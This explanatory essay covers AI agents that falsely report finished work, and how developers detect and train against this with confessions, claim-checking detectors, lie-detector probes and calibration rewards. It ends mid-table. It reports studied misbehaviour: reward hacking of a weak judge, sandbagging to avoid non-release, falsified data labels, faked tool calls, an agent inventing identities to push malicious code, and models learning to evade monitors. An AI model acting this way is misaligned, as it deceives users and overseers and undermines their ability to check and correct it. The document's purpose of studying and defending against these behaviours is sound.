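Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which people can report themselves, collect the reward and keep what they gained from the offence. In the 40-file case, the agent could claim a full review, earn 0.55 on average, and then earn a further reward for listing the nine unopened files. An agent that had finished the review would earn 1 plus the same further reward for confirming it, so the further reward does not affect whether trying to finish is worthwhile.

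This arrangement leaves the reward for the false report in place. The agent may still write "all 40 files" in its closing message, and a user who reads only that message is no better off. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. A confession is useful to the overseer if someone reads it and acts on it, but acting on it could undermine the method. If later training penalises the original answer because of what the model confessed, the model again has an incentive to hide the failure.

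#### Why the truth might be the easier route

A model that can fool the first grader might also fool the judge. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward, not that the judge is harder to fool.

One example is a hard programming problem where an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training favours the trick. The model must then report whether it used the trick. If a denial would also fool the judge half the time, an honest confession needs only a better than even chance of convincing the judge to be the better choice. That is easy to achieve because the model can point to the line of code that contains the trick, and confirming one identified fault is much less work than searching the whole answer for faults.

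The argument depends on how often false denials succeed. If a judge accepts 95% of false denials and 90% of honest admissions, lying has the higher expected reward. A judge that reads only the closing report on the 40 files, for instance, would have little reason to doubt a confession that repeats the report's claims. The judge needs to see enough of the transcript that a false confession risks being caught, but it doesn't need to know the right answer in advance.

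#### The word-count experiment

Barak and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. A deliberately weak judge, which was bad at counting, scored both the answers and the confessions.

The model learned to write a number in brackets after each sentence, such as "(12)", whether or not the sentence had that many words. In a letter that was supposed to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, the first sentence was labeled 12 but had 11 words. The judge often accepted the labels, and it became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule as training went on.

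The confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end they identified nearly all the failures. In the letter example, the model confessed that it had labelled the sentences but had not met the counts. The judge could not reliably find a miscounted sentence in an unfamiliar text, but it could check one the model pointed out.

This is good evidence that a confession can be more honest than the answer it describes, even when the same weak judge scores both. But the case is favourable, because the model's reasoning already contained a caveat that its counts might not be exact, and anyone can check them by counting. A confession that a security review was too shallow would be much harder to check.

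Barak and colleagues later compared the model's confessions before and after training, using several kinds of bad behaviour that the training had not covered. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, it became much more likely to admit that it had failed an objective rather than say it was unsure.

Results seemed to get worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose because a high score would stop the developer from releasing it. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explicitly give the reason. Overseers may therefore learn from a confession what an agent did but not why, so they should be careful about using confessions to diagnose motives.

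### Confessions after an honest mistake

Barak and colleagues also found that models are less likely to confess when they broke the rules out of confusion than when they did so intentionally. This fits their argument, since a model can only show the judge a trick it knows it used.

In the 40-file review, a strategic agent that earns a separate reward for honesty has good reason to list the nine files it did not review. The sincere agent believes it covered everything, so its confession repeats the mistake in its report. An honesty reward can make an agent disclose what it has evidence of. It may also prompt the agent to check its work again, and some confused agents will find their mistake that way, but the reward itself contains no information about the missing files.

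Confession training therefore changes the mix of errors that remain. Suppose an agent makes 100 false reports, 60 of them strategic and 40 sincere. Its confessions correct 90% of the strategic reports and 20% of the sincere ones:

| | Before confession | Corrected | Still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Sincere | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 38 |

The number of uncorrected reports falls by more than half, which is a worthwhile improvement. But sincere errors now make up 84% of those that remain, up from 40%. An overseer who sees the total fall might strengthen the honesty reward further, even though only six strategic reports remain uncorrected.

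If an agent is trained to confess and confesses to nothing, the overseer can be more confident that it isn't knowingly hiding a failure, but learns much less about whether the work is right.

### Whether honesty carries over to other tasks

A developer can build only a limited number of impossible tasks, and wants the model to learn from them to report failures in general. The model might instead learn something narrower, such as reporting error codes returned by tools.

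Other researchers' results seem to fit the narrow lesson better. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 always reported a missing document but usually didn't report a missing download tool. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in most of the OverclaimBench reviews they left incomplete, although nothing in those reviews was broken. The agent stopped reading on its own, so it received no error message that might have triggered the behavior it learned in training.

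OpenAI's own figures for the GPT-6 models also suggest that some of the honesty carries over to ordinary work, though much less than tests designed to provoke false reports would imply. The company replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks and had a monitor grade each result by severity. It describes overclaiming success and overstating confidence as typical of the less severe cases, which affected 19.5% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.6% with Astra, a fall of 30%. On OpenAI's provocation test for coding reports, the fall was 75%. GPT-6 Sol did even better on the updated version of that test, but its less severe cases on the replayed tasks fell by only about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the less severe cases include other kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI did record fewer flags for deception and for concealed uncertainty.

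Apollo Research found a larger improvement in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained how false data would harm the models under study, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. However, in some of the runs where it did falsify labels, Astra repeated the false claim to a person who asked about it or withheld a correction.

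#### Models that recognise a test

In Apollo's tests, Astra reasoned that it was being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 51% of samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

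The concern is especially serious for training on impossible tasks, because it rewards honesty in situations a developer has set up, and a model may learn to recognise them. A model that admits failure whenever a task looks rigged will pass tests built from rigged tasks and may still overclaim elsewhere.

OpenAI has some evidence that recognising tests does not explain the whole reduction. When it excluded every case in the replayed coding tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. The comparison covers all serious misbehaviour, not just false reports, and it can't rule out awareness that the model did not write down. Unwritten awareness is a greater concern for Astra than for earlier models because OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely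 to reveal misbehaviour.

Confession training may suffer less from this problem. Its judge needs no answer key, so developers can ask for confessions in all their training tasks instead of in a special set of honesty tests. Barak and colleagues hope that models will then learn to confess accurately everywhere, but they had not yet tried the method at that scale.

#### Honesty towards other people

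An agent that reports honestly to its user may still deceive other people. AISI placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra invented identities to trick outside software developers into accepting malicious code. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not tell how far the same behaviour would occur in a real one. A company whose agents deal with customers or suppliers should still test those exchanges separately.

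#### Withholding a kind of failure from training

To test whether honesty has transferred, a developer needs tasks that differ from the training tasks in more than wording. For the 40-file agent, the developer could train on missing files and broken tools, and leave out every task in which the agent merely stops early. The developer would then give the trained agent and a copy without this training the same long reviews, which both are able to finish, and count how often each hides that it left files unopened. If the trained agent does this less often, its honesty has carried over to tasks without error messages.

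The developer should also record how many files each copy opens and how many reviews it completes. A trained agent that admits every gap but now stops after 12 files has become more honest but does less work. The effort inequality predicts this result when the reward for admissions is too high.

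## Detecting false reports

A developer can withhold reward only from the false reports that somebody catches, and an overseer with thousands of sessions can't compare every report with its transcript by hand. A program can do much of the checking by splitting each report into separate claims, linking each claim to the tool call or output that would support it, and flagging claims that the record contradicts or doesn't support.

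### Linking claims to evidence

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that finds the links and leaves the judgement to a human reviewer. It runs alongside a coding agent and works in three steps:

1. *Save the record.* Ordinary software copies the session's messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them.
2. *Group the entries.* A language model joins related entries into units of work, such as a command and its output, and sorts these into phases such as planning, inspecting and validating.
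3. *Add the links.* The model marks how the units relate, for instance that a command produced a file, a test checked a change, or a result supports a claim.

The reviewer starts from the agent's final claim and follows the links back to the evidence. In one of two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to an established Python library and reported a passing test run. From the links, the reviewer could see what each test covered, which the agent had not explained in its report. The agent had tested the main behaviour first, then added a safeguard for missing data and tested that separately.

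Kim and colleagues did not measure how many false reports their system helps people catch. They warn that the model's groups and links may be wrong, so the interface keeps the original records accessible.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives detection rates for Sauron, a system that reaches its own verdicts. One model searches the transcript and the final state of the computer and proposes findings, giving the location of the evidence for each. A separate checker opens that location and rejects any finding that the evidence doesn't support. In one example, an agent's saved report listed a user's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48.

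The researchers tested Sauron by inserting faults into an agent's runs and pairing each of the 637 faulty versions with a clean one. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean versions. A simpler judge that received the whole transcript detected 84% and flagged 13%, so access to the transcript is not enough. The runs all came from one agent doing personal-assistant work, and real false reports may be harder to spot than inserted faults.

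The checker also needs instructions to check the report itself. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) asked a model to check every step of simulated customer-support runs. It caught all 200 faults that left the agent's reply unchanged and flagged none of 100 clean runs. In other runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply. The model flagged one of these promises every time, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. A judge can evidently follow an agent's work closely and still accept a false sentence about it, which is a good reason to extract the claims first.

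### Missing evidence and contrary evidence

A claim may be true even if nothing in the transcript supports it. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) audited financial analyses by 18 combinations of model and agent software. Its auditor checked claims against the transcript, then checked any that the transcript did not settle against outside sources. It agreed with human experts about 92% of the time at each stage. If it had treated every unsupported claim as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of its flags would have been false alarms, because those claims were true.

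Missing support in the session record is stronger evidence against a claim about an action than against a claim about a fact. A model may have learned a company's revenue in training, but reading a file during the session leaves a record. If the record is complete and doesn't show the reads, that is strong evidence against "I read all 40 files".

Sometimes the available record is the wrong kind for checking a claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a person approves every external email. According to the paper, the agent's settings can't settle this, because they show an approval step but not which emails the agent sent. The paper narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses in March. One unapproved email of this kind in the log would contradict the narrower claim, but confirming it would require a complete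 log.

Omissions need different treatment because they leave no false sentence to flag. The overseer has to write down in advance what a complete report should cover, such as the number of files opened, and flag whatever is missing. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) applies this approach to evaluations of agents, requiring both evidence for each claim and a fixed list that makes omissions visible.

All of this assumes the record is genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the testing organisation METR into OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes a second log, written and stored by a process outside the agent's software. Entries missing from the agent's record reveal omissions, and entries found only in the agent's record reveal fabrications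 or rewriting. The outside log can't confirm that the agent's statements are true, since a logged message such as "all tests pass" proves only that the agent wrote it.

### Three uses of a flag

An overseer can respond to a flagged report by correcting it before the user reads it. For example, software can add "the transcript contains text from 31 of 40 files" to the report. The overseer doesn't need to know why the agent overclaimed, since the user needs the correction whether the agent was strategic, mistaken or acting out of habit. However, the correction doesn't make the agent less likely to overclaim next time.

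A flag can also block acceptance of the work. In an example from *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet with the host cities of 21 conferences. It claimed to be done after eight, but a separate auditor checked the spreadsheet, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled in.

Blocking works best for sincere errors, because the agent learns from the rejection what it missed. It can also contain the other two kinds of overclaiming, as long as the auditor checks the evidence, as Greenblatt's checklist did, instead of relying on the agent's word. Whatever the cause, the agent also needs a way to stop and admit failure if it can't finish. Otherwise, it can end the task only by making a claim that gets past the auditor.

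Finally, a developer can lower the training reward for flagged reports. This assumes that the agent misreports strategically or out of a learned habit, so that it has the evidence and training can discourage false reports. If the agent sincerely believes its report, the penalty may only teach it to hedge.

### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if serious cases are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of an agent's sessions are seriously misleading, close to the severe rate that *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found in public coding sessions. A detector catches 90% of these sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 sessions, it flags 180 of the 200 misleading ones and 490 of the others, so the share of its flags that are right is:

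180 ÷ (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

The same detector does much better on hard tasks, where false reports are common. The right-hand column uses the rate from OverclaimBench, where about 55% of runs were misleading.

| In 10,000 sessions | 2% misleading | 55% misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sessions flagged | 180 | 4,950 |
| Other sessions flagged | 490 | 225 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 96% |
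| Misleading sessions missed | 20 | 550 |
| Share of unflagged sessions that are misleading | 0.2% | 11% |

The detector's flags are more reliable on the hard tasks than on the ordinary sessions, but the absence of a flag is less reassuring. An unflagged report from an ordinary session is almost certainly not seriously misleading, while one in nine unflagged reports on the hard tasks is misleading.

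When misleading sessions are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few cases. If the detector caught every misleading session in the left-hand column, the share of correct flags would rise only from 27% to 29%. If it instead wrongly flagged only 1% of the other sessions, the share would rise to 65%. Similarly, according to *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that even a polygraph that worked as its sellers claimed would produce too many false positives to be useful for screening people for something rare.

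Small tests can't show that a judge's false-alarm rate is low enough to trust its flags. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, about 55% of its flags would be correct.

False alarms also accumulate over the claims in a report. If each report makes 20 true claims and the detector has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each claim, about a third of reports will get at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. An overseer should therefore measure false alarms per report as well as per claim.

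The harm from these mistakes differs across the three uses. A wrong correction does little harm if it quotes the relevant part of the transcript, because the user can see that the evidence doesn't contradict the report. A mistaken block adds a check. In training, a detector whose flags are right 27% of the time would penalise 490 acceptable reports along with 180 misleading ones. The developer would do better to apply the penalty on hard tasks, where most flags are right.

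An overseer can also use a low-compute detector to choose which sessions to inspect more closely, as *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* recommends. In its tests, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false successes as the best language model judge for the same amount of human review. If a second check with the same error rates examined the 670 flagged sessions in the left-hand column, it would confirm 162 misleading ones and about 25 others, so about 87% of the confirmed flags would be right. This again assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they use similar models.

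### What a detector of dishonesty misses

Some detectors look for signs of dishonesty instead of comparing the report with the transcript. Many use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) aims to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. If the 40-file agent believes that it read every file, even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would not flag its report.

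Tests of these detectors often leave out sincere errors too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asked a model each question five times to establish what it normally believed, and dropped the questions it got wrong. That is sensible for testing whether a probe can find knowledge that the model contradicts, but a high score doesn't show how the detector would treat the model's honest mistakes.

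Suppose an agent claims success 100 times and 30 of the claims are false. A lie detector catches 90% of knowing falsehoods and flags nothing else:

- If all 30 false claims are knowing, it flags 27. Of the 73 claims without a flag, three are false, or 4%.
- If ten are knowing and 20 are sincere, it flags nine. Of the 91 claims without a flag, 21 are false, or 23%.

In the second case, if the detector doesn't flag a claim, an overseer should lower the estimated chance that it is false only from 30% to 23%. The lack of a flag is even weaker evidence that a claim is true after a successful incentive fix. In the earlier confession example, 84% of the remaining false reports were sincere, and a lie detector would flag none of those.

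A probe may also react to something other than lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that a general deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. The paper suggests that different probes track different mixtures of honesty and correctness.

Comparing an agent's report with the transcript doesn't require knowing what the agent believed, but it can't show that the work is correct. Zhou and colleagues count a claim as grounded even when it repeats a tool's error, because the transcript supports it.

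### Training against a detector

Lowering the reward for reports that a detector flags as false may make an agent honest, or it may teach the agent to make false reports that the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which happens by training small language models on about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

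Three conditions favoured honesty:

- *A high detection rate.* When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. When it caught 57%, 93% were.
- *Less exploration.* Those two models learned from their own attempts, which let them discover what earned a high reward. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.
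- *A strong pull towards an honest model.* Developers can penalise a model for moving far from an earlier version. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as this penalty increased.

The first result is worse than the reporting inequality predicts. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 2 − 3*t*. Telling the truth should therefore bring more reward once the detector catches more than a third of lies, but models learning from their own attempts mostly lied until it caught about 70%. The likely reason is that detection is random in the inequality, while a model in training can learn which lies go undetected.

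A later study supports this explanation. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems where it could cheat, and penalised the cheating that a monitor detected. They compared real monitors with artificial ones that made mistakes at random, so the model had no pattern to learn. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once a model is trained against it.

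More capable judges remained more effective. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating but increased the pressure to evade the monitor. With probes, discarding flagged attempts did more than penalising them to keep the model from changing its internal activity to avoid detection, although some cheating continued. Without any monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems and in 60% of runs on the easy ones. In a separate task where the model gained by inventing biographical facts, a simple judge had no effect, but a stronger and more sensitive one suppressed the inventions.

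The benefit of easier problems is awkward for a developer trying to stop overclaiming, because flags are most reliable on hard tasks, which are also where agents claim to have finished when they haven't. A mixture of easy and hard tasks seems sensible, though Wong and colleagues did not test this for completion reports.

Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. This check is useful but can also fail. In three of the runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The second monitor should therefore use a different kind of evidence as well as a different model.

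Both studies used small models and fairly simple tasks, so their thresholds may not apply to a leading company's agents. Sauron's detection rate was also measured on an agent that had not trained against it. Sanayei and colleagues suggest using Sauron's verdicts as training rewards but leave testing this to future work.

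## Training and adjusting an agent's confidence

Penalties and detectors do little about an overclaim that matches the agent's own best estimate, so the estimate has to improve. An overseer can correct the agent's stated confidence using its past results, or a developer can train the agent to state its confidence more accurately.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues measured how far such estimates can be trusted on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software changes that average 107 lines across four files. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. One agent attempted each task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success in four conditions:

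- Before the work, it could read the project's files but not run or change anything.
- During the work, it saw the coding agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished change and judged whether it was correct.
- In a second version of the last condition, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

The table uses AUROC for discrimination and *expected calibration error* for calibration. The calibration error is the gap between average confidence and actual success within each group of similar-sized estimates, averaged across the groups, so a perfect score is zero.

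| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

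The estimates made after the work were 34 to 55 points too high and barely separated solved tasks from failed ones. Their AUROC was 0.58, which means that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed task 58% of the time.

Seeing the finished work didn't help the models tell successes from failures. All three did this slightly better before the work began, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one task, a web browser needed a new dark-mode setting. The estimator first gave the agent a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the setting's exact internal name. After seeing a plausible change, the estimator raised this to 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy solution distracts from how hard the task was.

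Doubts during the work were no more informative. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its real success rate. If anything, the estimate fell further on the tasks that the coding agent went on to solve.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, at a little over twice the cost per task. On a change to a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer put the chance of success at 85% because the added line looked right. The reviewer told to find problems noticed that another function would drop the new field, and put it at 25%. That change failed too. But GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points), so the instruction lowered its estimates without making it better at telling the two apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell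 more on failures than on successes, which suggests that they found some real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant.

These results look more like sincere error than strategic misreporting, because the estimator had not done the work and nothing in the set-up rewarded it for approving, though a learned habit of approving plausible code would produce much the same numbers. Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the results well, because in a comparison on 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini gave higher estimates to GPT's changes, and GPT did solve more tasks.

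### What recalibration can fix

The easiest remedy is to leave the agent unchanged and correct its confidence estimates. *Platt scaling*, a standard method, fits an S-shaped curve to past estimates and results, and uses it to convert new estimates. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the estimates GPT made after finishing its work, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Looking for bugs had reduced it only to 0.30.

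The fitted curve did not change discrimination, because it keeps the estimates in the same order and AUROC depends only on that order. If the curve converts 90% to 38% and 60% to 32%, for example, the first task still ranks above the second. An overseer with time to inspect only the half of the tasks with the lowest estimates would pick the same half as before. When the ranking carries so little information, the curve should also be nearly flat, with most corrected estimates close to the overall success rate of 35%.

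The correction is still useful for deciding whether to check. Suppose accepting a faulty change costs $100 and checking it costs $30. If the agent states 73% confidence that the change is correct, accepting it unchecked has an expected cost of $27, which is less than the cost of checking, so the overseer skips the check. Correcting the confidence to 35% raises the expected cost to $65, which makes the check worthwhile. The correction is reference class forecasting, with the agent's own estimate treated as one more fact about the case.

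To improve discrimination, a correction must use more than the model's stated confidence. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) record a model's past tasks, including its stated confidence, the result, and a short lesson the model wrote after seeing the result. For a new task, their software finds the 50 most similar past cases in which the model was about as confident and calculates their success rate. It then shows the model past cases, asks for a new estimate, and averages that estimate with the success rate.

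A common alternative has the model answer ten times and measures how far the answers agree. This method distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones at least as well in 23 of 24 comparisons and had a much lower calibration error, even though the model answered only once. The advantage was largest on coding and agent tasks. In the agent tests, setting aside the tenth of jobs with the lowest confidence raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points.

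A company that can't retrain its agent can use this method if it has graded enough past jobs. Zhang and colleagues had about 500 per model for SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks. They also tried using one model's graded jobs to adjust another model's confidence. This usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but it failed when the two models made different mistakes. A company that replaces its model should therefore check a sample of the new model's work before relying on the old model's graded jobs.

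### Why the Brier score draws out the true estimate

Developers who can train the agent usually start from the Brier score. Suppose the agent's real chance of success, given the evidence it has, is *p*, and it states *q*. The score deducts (1 − q)² if the agent succeeds and q² if it fails, so the average deduction is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent's choice of *q* affects only the first term on the right, (q − p)². This term is zero when the agent states its real chance and positive when it states a higher or lower one. The agent therefore earns the most on average by stating its real chance.

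The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the loss due to uncertainty about the outcome. For an agent with a 35% chance of success, it averages 0.2275 even if the agent reports its confidence honestly. The agent can reduce this loss only by changing *p*. Getting better at the task reduces it once *p* rises above 0.65, but deliberately failing also reduces it, because *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when *p* is zero.

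### A bonus for sounding confident

Now suppose that something else in training favours confidence, such as the easily swayed judges that Advani tested. We can represent this as a bonus of *b* times the stated confidence. The average reward becomes:

bq − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Raising *q* slightly earns *b* per unit and costs 2(q − p) per unit. The two balance when:

q = p + b/2, or 1 if that is smaller

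With *p* at 0.35 and *b* at 0.5, the agent maximizes its average reward by reporting 60% confidence. That report earns 0.0625 more on average than reporting 35%, so training will push the agent toward 60% even though the scoring rule alone rewards honesty.

The agent overstates its chance of success by 25 points, up to a maximum of 100%. An overseer with past results could correct a stated 60% to 35%, but the agent states 100% for every job with a real chance of 75% or more, and no correction can recover the differences between those jobs. With a bonus of 2 or more, the agent would state 100% every time.

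Calibration training is therefore also an incentive fix, and it fails while another reward favours confidence. A developer who trains an agent on the Brier score and then on users' approval may undo the first stage. Doubling the weight on the Brier score halves the inflation, but the reward for correct work has to rise with that weight, or the agent may start failing on purpose.

A developer can't tell from the numbers alone whether an agent is overconfident because of its reward or because of bad judgement. A bonus of 0.76 would turn a real chance of 35% into a stated 73%, the average that GPT-5.2-Codex gave, but bad judgement would produce the same gap. Training should help to distinguish the two, because judgement ought to improve as the agent learns from its results, whereas a bonus keeps the estimates high however long the training lasts. If overconfidence levels off well above zero,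 the developer should look for a reward that favours it, though a model that has reached the limit of what it can learn might level off in the same way.

### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

A scoring rule with no reward for correct work can destroy accuracy even without a bonus. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which was perfectly calibrated because the answers were all wrong.

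Their own method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, adds a reward for being right. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the agent earns:

c − (q − c)²

An agent that states its real chance *p* of being right scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This rises with *p*, so the agent does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating honestly how likely that is. An agent with a 35% chance of being right scores 0.12 on average if it says so. If it states 73% instead, it averages −0.02, slightly less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

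Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone:

| | Rewarded for correctness only | With calibration reward |
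|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC on HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average calibration error on six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Platt scaling can't produce this rise in AUROC. In training, the model could learn to lower its confidence on particular questions, such as those with a paragraph missing. Telling the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty instead helped little, reducing its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The confidence-trained model's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and it sometimes put high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

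#### Changes in 2026

Later researchers tested the method with tools and on unfamiliar questions. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that a tool's effect on confidence depends on the kind of tool. They looked at questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. With a search tool and training in its use, the model's average confidence in its wrong HotpotQA answers rose from 86% to 97%. With a tool for running code, its confidence in wrong answers to competition mathematics fell from 97% to 87%. Their explanation is that faulty code often returns an error, while a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having searched as a reason to believe its answer. Reviewing a file is probably more like searching, since opening a file returns text whether or not the agent notices the fault in it.

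Xuan and colleagues also found that the reward used by Damani and colleagues could reduce accuracy. For their smallest model, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%, while calibration error improved from 0.53 to 0.09 and AUROC from 0.60 to 0.94. The model had probably learned to give up on many questions and report near-zero confidence, which improves both confidence measures despite the lost accuracy.

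The formula p² helps explain why. A question with a 10% chance of success gives an honest agent an expected reward of only 0.01, hardly more than giving up. Xuan and colleagues' alternative reward is at least 1 for any correct answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. If the confidence terms for right and wrong answers both have a weight of 1, the expected reward for the same question is 0.11. With this reward the model kept its accuracy, at 45.5%, but its calibration error was still 0.30.

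Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, had the model state a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. For correct answers, they penalised a gap between the two numbers. For wrong answers, they penalised confidence in the reasoning that had led there. They trained a version of the Llama model on mathematics and compared three rewards:

| Reward | Accuracy on mathematics | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
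|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.53 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 52.1% | 0.28 |
| Lee and Lee's reward | 56.7% | 0.19 |

So the second number recovered over half of the lost accuracy and also improved calibration on unfamiliar questions.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the method to several answers at once, each with its own confidence, and tested it on questions, medical diagnoses and small programs. An agent's report also contains several claims, so the method could be extended to give one probability for "I opened every file" and another for "I found every serious fault". A single probability for the whole report can hide a large difference between the two.

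### Confidence reward hacking

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use the term *confidence reward hacking* for what happens when a model answers wrongly because a wrong answer with low confidence pays better than an honest attempt. They consider any scheme that pays f(q) for a correct answer and g(q) for a wrong one, and prove that it avoids rewarding this behaviour exactly when three conditions hold:

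1. *Honesty pays best.* For every real chance of success, stating that chance earns at least as much on average as stating any other. In symbols, f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q at every *q*, where the dashes mark rates of change.
2. *Confidence pays in the right direction.* Stating more confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one.
3. *Being right pays even without confidence.* As confidence approaches zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

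A reward for correctness alone meets all three conditions because it ignores confidence, so the conditions don't ensure that a model becomes calibrated. To ensure calibration, the rewards must change with confidence at every level. A bonus for sounding confident breaks the first condition.

The third condition limits how heavily a developer can weight the Brier score. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus *k* times the Brier deduction. With zero confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme is safe only if *k* is at most 1. The table shows the average reward for honest attempts, compared with the 0 that the model gets by answering wrongly on purpose with no confidence:

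| Real chance of success | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 35% | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 |

When *k* is 1, every attempt is worth making, but when *k* is 2, a model that reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is its chance of success. This is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by failing deliberately.

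Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with each scheme on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two sources at random. Accuracy depended on how hard the questions were:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
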